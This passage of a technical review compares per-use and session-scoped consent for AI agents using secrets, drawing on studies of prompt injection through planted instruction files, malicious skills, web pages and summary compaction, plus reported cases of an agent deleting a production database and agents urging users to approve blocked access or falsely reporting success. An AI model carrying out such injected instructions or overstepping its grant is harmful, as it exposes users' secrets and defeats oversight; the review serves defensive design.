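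The first two rows give the cleaner comparison. Both groups saw prompts for the same seven actions that went beyond the task, but the second group saw eight fewer harmless prompts. The second group refused slightly fewer of the seven actions, though the difference is small enough to be chance. If seeing fewer prompts were enough to make people more careful, that group should have refused more. Its members may also have trusted the requests more because a model had already filtered them.

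This result shows that a moderate cut in prompts doesn't reliably make people more careful. But eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer goes from 100 prompts a day to 20.

The group that set its own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that answered every prompt (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules themselves caused little of this difference, since people set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask". Of the 148 actions beyond the task that went ahead, 133 went ahead because the person approved a prompt. The time saving was also uncertain, because setting the rules took much of the time that people saved by answering fewer prompts.

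The 66.8% approval rate partly reflects who saw the prompts. People who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, so those prompts went only to more permissive people. But this can't explain why the group also blocked less overall, since that figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The study didn't test this, but it would be a concern for session-scoped consent, which also starts with a decision about what the agent may do later.

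### How rare the prompts become

The second premise depends on what the grant covers. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day, and five of them are for uploads that use the deployment token in a single session. A session grant for those uploads removes four prompts and leaves 96. A grant for every shell command would remove far more, but it would also cover commands the developer has never considered. For a browser agent that asks only for logins, a session grant removes a larger share of the prompts because there are few others.

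ConLeash is an attempt to cut prompts without giving the agent unlimited use of a tool. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built it to sit between an agent and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. It describes each tool call by four properties: the scope of what the call reads, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what effects the call has, such as reading, writing or deleting. Together these form a boundary,

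φ = ⟨input scope, output destination, sensitivity, effects⟩.

When the approver allows a boundary φ′ for future use, a later call with boundary φ runs without a prompt if

φ ⊑ φ′,

which means that the new call is no broader than the approved one on any of the four properties. The approval can also name particular resources, such as one folder. If a call falls outside every approved boundary, the approver gets a new prompt with a choice of how much to allow, such as a search of one file or of its whole folder. Users can also set prohibitions that no later approval overrides.

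In the release example, the developer could let the agent read source files in the project folder without further prompts. If the agent then tried to open a file containing the deployment token, ConLeash should prompt the developer again because the data is more sensitive. This depends on a language model classifying the call correctly before fixed rules determine the decision.

### What the ConLeash study found

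Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people, nine of whom used AI agents at least daily. Each person completed six tasks, three with ConLeash and three with a conventional prompt offering "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". The conventional "Always Allow" covered every later use of the tool, whatever the arguments. The researchers varied which tasks went with which interface and which interface came first.

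The agent's actions in these six tasks were prerecorded. In four tasks, the agent did what the user asked and then did something the user hadn't asked for. For example, it emailed a project update to the intended recipients, then sent confidential revenue data to outside contractors.

People chose a bounded "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% for the unbounded version in the conventional interface. ConLeash let 41.9% of tool calls run without a new prompt because they fell within a boundary the person had already approved. Fifteen of the 16 people preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

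This is good evidence that people use a reusable permission more readily when it has clear limits. It also shows that limited reuse can remove a substantial share of prompts. Designers of session grants could apply both findings by letting developers choose a narrow scope in the prompt itself.

The study provides much less evidence about attention. ConLeash prompted people again when the agent crossed a boundary, but Li and colleagues don't report how often people refused those requests, which is the number needed to test the attention argument. People also agreed more strongly that they could decide "quickly without much deliberation" when they used ConLeash. That is a good usability result, but if the first premise is right, people should deliberate more over the prompts that remain.

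Before the study, only three of the 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. Yet they rarely chose it in the conventional interface during the study. They may have been more cautious because a researcher supervised each session by video call, or the tasks may have been too short for the prompts to become annoying. Either way, the 46.3% figure may not carry over to daily work.

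The study doesn't test session expiry either. ConLeash's rules can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", and the study didn't compare a permission that ended with the session against one that continued. It also doesn't test resistance to an attacker. Li and colleagues assume that the agent software and tool servers are generally honest but may have bugs or excessive permissions. The agent in the recordings overstepped, but it didn't adapt its requests to get approval.

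A separate test without approvers gives some idea of how many prompts would remain. Li and colleagues replayed all 1,435 tool calls from 50 working sessions collected from six developers. Of these, 291 crossed a boundary the user would already have approved. ConLeash detected 278 of them, and a permission for the whole tool detected none.

An average session of 29 calls had about six crossings. These were ordinary work sessions, so most of the crossings were presumably legitimate. A developer using ConLeash would see far fewer prompts than calls, but it would still be normal to get another request mid-session.

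### Which prompts disappear

Fewer prompts can improve decisions even if people's habits don't change, because the share of harmful requests among the remaining prompts may rise. In the earlier example, one request in 1,000 was harmful and the expected loss from approving a request was 2.4 minutes. If software removes 84% of the prompts, and all of those are harmless, the harmful request is one of the remaining 160. The expected loss then rises to 15 minutes, so reading the prompt is clearly worthwhile.

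Showing fewer prompts doesn't help if the software removes the prompt for the harmful request, because the attack then goes ahead without anyone deciding on it.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated this trade-off with an approver who becomes more likely to say yes after each prompt in a session of ten tasks. Under their central assumption about fatigue, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the software prompted for everything and in 62% when it never prompted. Prompting only for amounts and new payees gave 31%, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions the software now allowed without a prompt.

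These figures allow a rough estimate of how well the simulated approver handled the prompts it saw. If 62% is the share of attacks that succeed unchecked, the approver allowed more than half of them when asked about everything. Under the selective policy, 37 percentage points' worth of attacks still needed approval, and the approver allowed 6, or about one in six. It did much better with fewer prompts, but the attacks that never reached it cancelled nearly all of the gain. The comparison is imperfect because payments to strangers may also be easier to recognise as harmful.

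The ranking of the policies depended on how much fatigue Kodathala and colleagues assumed, and they had no data from people to set that level. They therefore conclude only that fewer prompts help if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter. Reusable grants made no difference in this simulation, because none of the tasks repeated a similar action.

Another of their simulations did include a grant that lasts at most one session. The agent obtained approval to send something and then tried to send to a different recipient. Offering a grant reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero for the simulated approver that reads the prominent fields. For one that approves 30% of requests without reading, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because approving the grant without reading it also approved its later uses. With 20 trials per setting, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference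 is large.

This is a problem for the argument that fewer prompts help people who have stopped reading them. A session grant for the deployment token also removes the wrong prompts. After the first approval, uploads no longer need a decision, even though they are among the most consequential actions in the release. The prompts for test commands and file edits continue as before.

### Sandboxing as another way to reduce prompts

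A sandbox removes different prompts, since the agent prompts the developer only when a command needs access outside it. The developer no longer has to approve each test run, because a test that goes wrong in the sandbox can do only limited damage.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%" in the company's internal use of Claude Code. It doesn't give the number of users, the period or the counting method. It also doesn't measure whether people made better decisions on the remaining prompts, so the figure is evidence only that they were interrupted less. Anthropic's published approval rates don't show whether decisions improved either, because they don't compare users with and without a sandbox.

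Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. A compromised agent with open network access can send out any secret it can read, and one with open file access may be able to escape the sandbox by changing something outside it. In Claude Code, the operating system enforces both limits, including on any programs a command starts. Network traffic goes through a proxy, which prompts the user about new domains.

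Allowing a domain can permit more than the developer expects. Suppose the developer allows the package registry's domain so that the agent can download dependencies. If the registry accepts uploads at the same domain, the network rule alone won't distinguish them from downloads. The sandbox could then let an agent with access to the token needed to publish upload a release without a prompt. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted network paths led Anthropic to revise its designs.

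The sandbox may also cover only part of the agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the file tools, Model Context Protocol servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) still run directly on the user's machine. Running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine restricts these too.

The web version of Claude Code also checks each use of the user's Git credentials in the same way, however often the agent pushes. The real credentials stay outside the sandbox, and a proxy attaches them only after checking the operation, for instance that the agent is pushing to the configured branch.

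Sandboxing is therefore more likely than a session grant to improve attention, because it removes prompts for actions whose damage it can contain and keeps them for actions that leave the sandbox. A developer could use a sandbox for routine commands and still approve every use of the deployment token.

### Asking at a known moment

The third premise has a precedent in smartphones. Apps used to request all their permissions at installation, before the user had seen what they did. Phones now usually request permission when an app first needs a resource, and they save the answer. The request makes more sense then, because someone who has just tapped a button to find nearby restaurants can see why the app needs their location. An earlier proposal by Roesner and colleagues (2012), which Li and colleagues cite, goes further and ties permission to something the user explicitly does.

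A session grant at the start of a release has a similar advantage. The developer has just asked for the release and knows it needs the deployment token. A prompt for the same token an hour later may interrupt other work.

There is little direct evidence that this timing leads to better decisions about agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at intermediate points to confirming it all at the end. But people may prefer a schedule that doesn't make them more accurate.

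Phone permissions also show the weakness of asking once, because the answer applies to later uses that may have a different purpose. Someone who allows location access for a restaurant search may not want the app to record their location overnight. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites a field study of Android permissions by Wijesekera and colleagues (2015) as evidence that whether an action is acceptable can depend on its context. An agent's context changes more than a typical app's, because the agent chooses new actions as it works and reads new material that may contain a prompt injection.

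### Broad opening requests

The main objection to the third premise is that an opening request is broader and therefore harder to judge. When the release begins, the final package doesn't exist yet, so the developer can't inspect it. A prompt at upload can show the exact file, version and destination.

People seem to find it difficult to decide in advance. In the simulated day, every action involving private information went beyond the task, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of them without blocking anything the task needed. Only 10 of 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable because they didn't know which actions were coming, but they then approved most of those requests.

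People also have trouble foreseeing what a broad permission allows. Li and colleagues showed their 16 participants four scenarios in which "Always Allow" led to an action the user hadn't intended. Most said they hadn't expected the result, and the median concern rating was the highest possible.

But a session grant can be narrow. It can be limited to the deployment token, one package and one registry, allow two uploads, and expire when the release ends. The developer can judge that request from what they already know, without predicting everything the agent will do. The ConLeash results partly support this argument, since people were more willing to reuse permissions with specific limits.

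Even specific limits can't cover the contents of a package that the agent hasn't built. The developer approves only where the package may go, so an attacker could hide a change inside it. Giving up later prompts removes a valuable check if the developer would have compared each package with the source code, but it makes little difference if they would have read only the command, which would look the same with an altered package.

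Wang and colleagues raise the related problem that limits set at the start of a session don't adapt as the task changes, and session-wide approvals only widen what the agent may do. Expiry partly solves this, because the permissions the developer added during the session disappear when it ends. Until then, the agent keeps each permission even after finishing the part of the task that needed it. Separate grants for building, testing and uploading would fix this but would require more prompts.

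### Whether a later request stands out

Suppose the developer has approved uploads of one package to one registry, and the agent then asks to use a different secret. The difference from the earlier grant gives the developer a reason to be suspicious. A prompt could show the existing grant next to the new request and highlight what has changed.

The contrast helps only if the harmful request falls outside the grant, few other prompts surround it, and the developer reads it. An upload within the grant produces no prompt. The replayed ConLeash sessions suggest that legitimate requests to go beyond an earlier permission are common, which makes a harmful one stand out less.

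The developer expects a request for access at the start of the release, so an attacker could also have a compromised agent ask for a second secret then and present it as part of the setup. Under per-use consent, the agent would have to ask for that secret separately before using it, and the developer might wonder why.

There appears to be no published study that compares session-scoped and per-use consent with real people facing malicious requests. The closest experiments each lack something:

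| Experiment | Approvers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Advance rules and per-action approval | 113 people | An attacker, and grants that end with a session |
| ConLeash | 16 people | Refusal rates, session expiry and an attacker |
| Hossain and colleagues' displays | 80 people | Any form of reusable consent |
| Anthropic's dangerous command | 1,053 people | A comparison with session grants |
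| Kodathala and colleagues' prompting policies | Simulated | Real people |

A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to per-use or session-scoped consent, give them enough ordinary prompts to become used to approving, and include harmful requests both inside and outside the session grant. The requests outside the grant would show whether a later prompt stands out. Those inside it would show how many harmful actions people would have refused if prompted for each use. Without this second measurement, session-scoped consent could look better only because people saw fewer of the attacks.

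Until someone runs such an experiment, the possibility that people read more carefully when they see fewer prompts is a weak reason to replace per-use consent with session-scoped consent for an important secret. The case is stronger when the realistic alternative is a standing grant, because a developer who would otherwise allow uploads permanently gets a grant that expires, even if they read no more carefully than before.

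## What an agent can do after a session is approved

Two other arguments for session-scoped consent don't depend on how carefully people read prompts. First, a developer who grants access at the start decides before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. Second, a mistaken approval stops working when the session ends. Both arguments have some merit, but neither early approval nor expiry limits what a compromised agent can do with the deployment token while the grant lasts.

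### Consent before the agent reads anything

Prompt injection can shape a request only after the agent has read the injected text. Suppose the developer opens a fresh session, asks for a release and immediately grants use of the deployment token for one package and one registry. If the agent has read only the developer's instruction, injected text cannot have influenced the registry, the stated reason or the timing of the request. That is no longer certain if the agent makes the same request an hour later, after reading documentation and build output.

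*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested a version of this idea with software in place of the approver. Before a browser agent loaded any page, the test service received a list of the access that the user's task named, so injected text could not change the list. The service later refused any access that was not on it. In all 70 attack runs with this check, the agents still sent the attacker's request and the service refused it. The service let the agents complete the action in all 73 runs in which the user's task had named it.

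The check works only if the list is specific. In one variant, the task specified one account and the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the two models tested, submitted the account the page requested in all five runs. The check blocked these requests because it compared accounts. It would have let them through if the list had specified only the application.

The user also has to know the details in advance. If the task is to follow a setup guide, the details come from the guide, so Hossen's check rejects them until the user restates the task. Hossen either supplied the list directly or extracted it from a few fixed sentence patterns. Software that derives such a list from ordinary instructions would make mistakes that this experiment couldn't reveal.

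The service in this experiment also compared every later request with the list. Without that comparison, early approval protects the developer's decision but not how the agent later uses the grant. If the grant covers any version of the package, an injection that arrives after approval can still lead the agent to upload an altered version.

### Projects and tasks that are hostile from the start

The attacker's text may already be in the project when the developer approves the session, although the timing argument assumes it arrives afterward. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) describes coding assistants that automatically load a repository's instruction file into the model's context. An attacker can plant text in a repository through a pull request or a compromised dependency. Once a developer has marked the folder as trusted, many actions can go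 ahead without further prompts.

*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) assumes a similar attacker, who places an instruction file in the project before the session starts. The attacker words it as ordinary engineering conventions so it doesn't conflict with the developer's request. The study looks only at whether the agent writes insecure code, not at the theft of secrets. In the release example, insecure code is still enough to cause harm, because a valid session grant would let the agent publish it.

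Extensions can also be malicious from the start. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) reports that developers import rule files, system prompts and agent skills from online sources. Someone who installed a malicious skill months ago may bring it into every new session. The same paper describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let injected text in source files turn on automatic approval of terminal commands. In that case the timing of consent doesn't matter, because the agent no longer asks for approval.

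An agent's first task can be risky even in a project the developer has good reason to trust. Setting up the project is a natural first task, and the agent takes the installation commands from the project's own files. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) points out that an attacker could change those instructions in a popular project through a pull request that edits only the documentation. Neither the agent nor the installation software checks whether a package's name, source and version match what the developer intended.

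An attacker may also have persuaded the user to request the task. In the earlier example of an urgent message from a fellow maintainer, the developer asks for a release because of the attacker's story, so they have already been deceived when they give consent at the start of the session.

Session-scoped consent can also come late. According to Anthropic, 1Password asks the user each time Claude needs a login during a task, so the first request may come after Claude has read several web pages. The timing argument is strongest when the developer opens a fresh session and trusted software asks for consent before the agent loads the project, and much weaker when the agent decides when to ask.

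### What expiry limits

Expiry has a clearer benefit when the alternative is a standing grant. Suppose a developer runs 100 agent sessions in six months and publishes a release in five of them. With a standing grant, an attacker could use the deployment token through an injection in any of the 100 sessions. Under session-scoped consent, the attacker would need a new approval to use it in the 95 sessions that don't publish a release.

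In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents keep old approvals. They recreated products' approval rules in software, built up approvals from harmless tasks, and ran 508 prompt injection cases with six language models. The study had no human participants. After 64 harmless tasks, when each approval covered a whole tool, attacks succeeded in 11% to 35% of cases for four models. The other two rarely attempted the harmful action, so their rates stayed near zero. When approvals did not carry over, no attack succeeded.

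Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it needed no new approval, so their result of zero shows that expiry brought the prompts back, but not that a person would have refused them.

Narrower approvals also made attacks less successful. For the same four models, attacks succeeded in about 2% to 12% of cases when old approvals covered a limited scope, and in 1% to 4% when they covered one exact resource. Some attacks still succeeded because a later, hostile task could use the same resource as an earlier, harmless one.

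How much expiry helps also depends on whether a session contains one task or many. Zhang and colleagues measured how many actions that normally need approval could run without it because of earlier approvals.

| Approval rules taken from | After 1 harmless task | After 64 harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | 12% | 84% |
| Codex | Not stated | 12% |
| OpenCode | Not stated | 11% |

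A developer who keeps one session open all day could build up permissions in much the same way before any expire. If the approval rules are broad, even the second task of the day starts with more access than the developer chose for it.

Expiry limits how long an attacker can use a grant, not how much harm they can do in that time. If an attacker takes control at time t_c, the grant ends at T, and the agent can use the secret at most v times an hour, the number of harmful uses N satisfies

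N ≤ v(T − t_c).

Suppose an agent can upload once a minute and an attacker takes control of it one hour into the session. The attacker then has time for 420 uploads in an eight-hour session and 60 in a two-hour session. The shorter session is better, but the attacker may need only one upload. Li and colleagues cite a coding agent in Cursor that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call. No practical time limit would have prevented that.

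An agent can also authorize further outside access that remains after the session ends. Deleting the stored login at that point wouldn't remove this access. In Hossen's tests without a defence, text on a web page led browser agents in a signed-in session to authorize such access in all 73 attack runs. 1Password accepts the risk that only Claude's own safeguards govern what it does after signing in, which includes authorizing access of this kind.

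Finally, expiry works only if the software checks the approval when the action takes effect. Otherwise, an agent can prepare an action while the approval is valid and carry it out after the approval has ended. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 fixed security advisories from three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent carried out. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script.

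Santos-Grueiro also tested agents whose approval ended partway through the work. In one set of coding tasks, when the publishing service checked only whether the resource had changed, it applied all 12 changes that had lost their approval, but it applied none when it also checked the approval. The models had the authorization rule in these tests, but without a notice that something had changed, they mostly went ahead. The service that carries out the upload has to enforce expiry because the agent may miss it.

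### When the attacker needs no further approval

The main drawback of session-scoped consent is that an attacker who compromises the agent after the developer has approved the session needs no further consent for any secret and action the grant covers. Under per-use consent, the developer would have had a chance to refuse each upload.

The grant may also cover more than the developer realizes. In PraisonAI, a toolkit for building agents, approving one shell command silently approved later commands in the same run (NVD, *CVE-2026-56074 Detail*, 2026). But the prompt implied consent to a single command (OSV, *GHSA-ffp3-3562-8cv3*, 2026).

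An example with invented numbers shows when this drawback outweighs the possible benefit of rarer prompts. Suppose an attacker compromises the agent after the session grant and makes ten independent attempts to use a secret. Under per-use consent, the developer wrongly accepts each attempt with probability 0.10. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is then 0.65, by the earlier formula for repeated chances.

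Under session-scoped consent, a secret covered by the approval is available immediately, so the attacker succeeds with probability 1.00. For an uncovered secret, if rarer prompts make the developer more careful and cut the chance of a mistaken approval to 0.03 per attempt, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 0.26.

| What the attacker wants | Per-use consent | Session-scoped consent |
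|---|---|---|
| A covered secret | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| An uncovered secret | 0.65 | 0.26 |

Let c be the share of attacks that seek a covered secret. Session-scoped consent has the lower overall success rate if

c × 1.00 + (1 − c) × 0.26 < 0.65,

which holds when c is below about 53%. If the attacker gets only one attempt, the condition becomes

c + (1 − c) × 0.03 < 0.10,

and the threshold falls to about 7%.

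More generally, if a mistaken approval has probability q under per-use consent and r for an uncovered secret under session-scoped consent, the threshold after k attempts is

c* = 1 − ((1 − q)/(1 − r))^k.

The following table keeps q at 0.10 and varies the other two numbers.

| Attempts (k) | Threshold if r = 0.03 | Threshold if r = 0.05 | Threshold if r = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5% | 2% |
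| 3 | 20% | 15% | 6% |
| 10 | 53% | 42% | 20% |
| 20 | 78% | 66% | 36% |

The case for session-scoped consent weakens quickly as r approaches q. If people read rare prompts no more carefully than frequent ones, r equals q and the threshold is zero. The experiments on attention give little support for a fall from 0.10 to 0.03, so the 53% figure is too favorable to session-scoped consent.

Limiting repeated requests also favours per-use consent in this comparison. A lockout after three refusals would lower the threshold to 20%. Session-scoped consent compares best with a per-use system that lets the agent keep asking, but that system is also the easier of the two to fix.

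The share of attacks that seek secrets covered by the session's approval is probably not low. An attacker who knows what the developer has approved will use that access first, and developers usually approve the secrets that the task needs most. For a library release, the approved secret is the deployment token, which also lets an attacker publish to everyone who uses the library.

The calculation counts only whether at least one attempt succeeds. In the ten-attempt example, per-use consent lets through one harmful use on average, while a session grant without a use limit lets through all ten. The number of harmful uses matters little if one altered release does all the damage, but it matters a lot for payments.

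The comparison also depends on the approver being fairly careful. Dropping per-use prompts reduces security very little if the approver would have said yes anyway, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

### Checking authority at every action

Some security specialists reject settling access at the start of a session. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* argues that authority should be enforced by software for each action and resource, "not granted once when the session opens and trusted from then on", because someone will talk the agent into using everything its credentials permit.

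In the article's main example, attackers took over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to attach their own email addresses to the accounts. The assistant was allowed to do this, but a separate check that should have confirmed who owned each account never ran. That check would have stopped the attack however persuasive the conversation was.

In an interview with 1Password, Fotis Chantzis, who leads agent security at OpenAI, says that an agent starts with one task and then decides it needs to do something else (Fowler, 2026, *OpenAI's Fotis Chantzis on why identity protocols weren't designed for agents*). With common login protocols, the main access decision happens at the beginning and isn't reconsidered when the work changes. 1Password supports checking access at each step, but it has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells software that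 controls how agents use credentials.

An obvious objection is that people can't review every action. Fowler writes that an agent can take dozens of actions in seconds, and that a developer who had to approve them all would stop reading the prompts or turn them off. Li and colleagues object to frequent prompts for the same reason, but they also object to letting a language model decide, because users can't inspect its reasoning and its answers can vary.

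This reply is convincing against asking a person every time, but most supporters of per-action authorization don't propose that. Software can check each action against fixed rules without interrupting anyone. HashiCorp, which makes the secret-management system Vault, has announced a design that allows an agent's action only if it falls within four sets of permissions at once:

allowed = H ∩ A ∩ C ∩ R.

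Here H is what the person may do, A is what the agent may do, C is the most that any agent may do on a person's behalf, and R is what the current request allows. An agent working for an administrator would therefore not get all of the administrator's access. HashiCorp describes the design but reports no tests against attackers. The design lets R cover a whole workflow instead of one request, so it is closer to a session grant than the term "per-request" suggests.

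Santos-Grueiro's checks took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler direct check, so speed is not a good reason to check only at the start. It is harder to connect each service to reliable records of what the user approved and whether that approval still applies.

Instructions to the agent are a poor substitute for a check by the service. Hossen told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorize new access, but 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. The service's check enforced the same rule and stopped every attack.

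Per-action checks can work with session-scoped consent. The developer approves a narrow set of actions once, and software compares every later action with that set. 1Password for Claude already does part of this by checking the website each time it fills in a login. The remaining disagreement is about which actions need a new human decision. Stack Overflow would require either human approval or a strict rule for irreversible actions, including payments, deletions and permission changes. Publishing a package belongs in the same group, because others may install it before the developer can withdraw it.

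Software can't decide whether an earlier approval covers a command just by comparing the command with the grant, because an altered package may go to the right registry under the right name. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of substitution in three production coding agents. When the approved action stayed the same but the content it used had changed, keeping the earlier approval raised the attack success rate by 30, 60 and 90 percentage points in the three agents. They had only two such cases, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but exact commands and exact resource names both clearly leave out information that matters.

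### Additions and renewals

A session grant rarely settles every access question. The agent may later ask for an addition, meaning a secret or action outside the current grant, or for a renewal after the grant expires. Either request gives an attacker a new chance to persuade the developer. By then the agent has usually read untrusted material, so the developer no longer has the advantage of deciding beforehand.

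When Claude requests another login from 1Password, the user confirms the choice with biometrics, such as a fingerprint. This shows that the right person answered, but not that the task needs the extra login. An attacker can present the extra access as an ordinary next step in a task the user wants to finish.

The persuasion can also begin outside the prompt. In 53 of Hossen's runs, the service blocked an agent's attempt to approve outside access. In 49 of them, the agent then used its final report to tell the reader to approve that access. Two other reports wrongly stated that the access had gone through. No person received these reports, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have followed the advice. But a user who did would have been acting on the attacker's suggestion, delivered by their own agent. Hossen recommends that the service tell the user directly what it refused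 and that designers assume the agent's report may contain text from the web page.

Each additional secret the developer approves for the session makes it more likely that the attacker's target is already available. A session that starts with one token and ends with five has become much riskier, even if each request seemed small.

Renewals may be even harder to judge. A developer might notice an unfamiliar secret, but a renewal is for the same secret, registry and task they have already approved, so it looks like a formality. Refusing it would also leave the work unfinished.

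Shorter sessions therefore help less than their length suggests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a grant expires every hour and the developer renews a compromised session 90% of the time. The attacker has a 0.90³, or about 73%, chance of still having access after three renewal prompts. Cutting the grant to 30 minutes would double the number of decisions, which could make the developer less careful about each one.

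An automated approver can make a similar mistake. Long-running agents often use compaction, which replaces an old conversation with a summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) describes an attack in which authorization software refuses a transfer to the attacker's account, but the summary later lists that transfer as unfinished work. The software then derives a new grant from the summary, allowing exactly one transfer, to the attacker. It enforces this narrow grant correctly, but the grant authorizes the transfer it had refused.

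In the main tests, a small model wrote the summaries. After compaction, attacks that an existing defence had previously blocked succeeded about as often as they did against an undefended agent. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* also proves a limit on what any authorizer can distinguish if it receives text without a record of who wrote it. The approver in these tests was software, but a developer who relies on the agent's summary to decide on a renewal would lack the same information.

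A renewal prompt should therefore use records that the agent can't rewrite. For the deployment token, the developer would need to see their original request, every upload since the first approval, and any related request that they or the software refused.

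## Limiting what a mistaken approval releases

Some developers will approve the wrong request even when they have reliable records. The damage depends on what the approval gives the agent. If it puts the deployment token in the agent's environment, an attacker can copy the token and keep using it, whereas an approval that only has other software make one upload limits the attacker to that upload.

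### Using a secret for the agent

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that many agent frameworks guide developers to store keys as unencrypted environment variables. Programs that the agent starts can usually read these keys.

A credential broker keeps the secret away from the agent. In Docker's sandboxes, the agent sees only a placeholder. When it sends a request, a proxy on the developer's machine adds the real credential before forwarding the request. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a similar proxy for healthcare agents, points out that an attacker who compromises the agent reaches the proxy but not the keys. The attacker can misuse the proxy while the compromise lasts but has no keys to use afterward.

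In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested the broker that their own company sells. Sandboxed code sent GitHub a request without a credential, and the request succeeded because the broker added one. The researchers found no trace of the credential in the sandbox's environment variables or files, or in the replies from three services that repeat back whatever they receive. All 16 checks passed, but that is a small number, and none covered redirects or a compromised destination.

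They also rated eight threats with and without the broker, multiplying likelihood by impact, each scored from one to five. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many privileges fell only from 20 to 15. These are the researchers' own judgments, but the difference makes sense because a token that can delete a repository can still delete it when a broker holds it.

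A broker therefore needs a way to check which uses the developer has approved. Yu and colleagues used public documentation to compare four secret managers and credential proxies, and found that none tied a person's approval to one exact operation. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype broker that gives the agent a narrow permission to act instead of a key, and it sets out a plan for evaluating the prototype.

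### SUDP, step by step

SUDP, the protocol proposed by Yu and colleagues, combines a broker with operation binding. They call the broker the custodian. It stores the secrets in encrypted form, and it can decrypt them only with a key that comes from the approver's passkey device. In the release example, an upload would work like this:

1. The agent makes its usual upload call, with a reference in place of the deployment token. Software converts the call into an exact operation in a fixed format, including the registry, the package and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the file.
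2. The custodian issues a random number that works once and expires within minutes.
3. Trusted software on the developer's device displays the operation. If the developer approves, the device signs a value computed from the operation and the one-time number. The same step produces the key that unlocks the stored secrets.
4. The device sends the signature and the key to the custodian over an encrypted channel. The agent may relay the message but can't read it.
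5. The custodian uses up the one-time number, checks the expiry, computes the value again from the operation it received and verifies the signature.
6. If everything matches, the custodian uploads the package with the token and returns only the result to the agent.

The signed value is

β = H(DS ‖ r ‖ H(o)).

Here o is the operation, r is the one-time number and H is a hash function (SHA-256 in the standard version). The symbol ‖ joins the pieces end to end. DS is a fixed label that prevents anyone from reusing a signature made for another purpose.

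Suppose the developer approves an upload to the public registry, and the agent then changes the destination to the attacker's registry. This creates a different operation o′. When the custodian checks the request, it computes

β′ = H(DS ‖ r ‖ H(o′)).

Because H(o′) differs from H(o), β′ differs from β and the signature doesn't match. The agent can't sign the new value because the signing key never leaves the developer's device. Swapping the file after approval also causes a signature mismatch, since the operation includes the file's hash. Resending the original approval fails because the custodian has already used up r.

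The fixed format matters as much as the hash. If two different operations could produce the same string, they would have the same hash, and the agent could substitute one for the other without breaking any cryptography.

A call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds on average, 0.76 milliseconds longer than a direct call with the token. Yu and colleagues measured this over 100 runs on a single machine, with software in place of the passkey device, so the figure excludes delays from the network, a real device and the developer reading the prompt. The protocol's own delay is negligible compared with the many seconds people take to read a prompt.

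### What the proofs assume

Yu and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that the custodian accepts an approval the developer's device never signed, or accepts the same one-time number twice. That chance is at most

N·ε_sig + ε_cr + q²/2^λ,

where N is the number of registered passkeys, ε_sig is the chance of forging a signature, and ε_cr is the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash. The last term covers the possibility that the custodian generates the same one-time number twice in q requests, when each number is λ bits long. With 128-bit numbers and a million requests, it is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

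This result depends on three conditions outside the cryptography. Two are the faithful display and exact execution described earlier. The third is that the description of the operation includes everything that affects what the token's authority is used to do. If the upload command reads the registry's address from a configuration file and the description omits that address, the agent can change the file after approval and the signature will still match.

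Faithful display is hard to achieve because a passkey device doesn't show what it signs. Kodathala and colleagues point out that a dishonest approval page could show one action and have the device sign another. Their machine-checked proofs for a similar design therefore assume an honest page. When they removed that assumption, the proof software found this attack.

In Yu and colleagues' model, the authorizer approves every request, so the guarantee they prove holds even for a developer who never reads a prompt. It ensures only that the approved operation runs within the approved limits. The proofs don't cover whether the developer was wise to approve it.

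Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that someone who controls the custodian while it is using a secret can read it. Session grants probably make this worse, because the custodian appears to need the unlocking key until a grant with repeated uses ends, whereas for a single upload it can erase the key immediately. That key unlocks everything the custodian stores for the user, so a long session puts more than the deployment token at risk.

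### Whether the approved action is the one that runs

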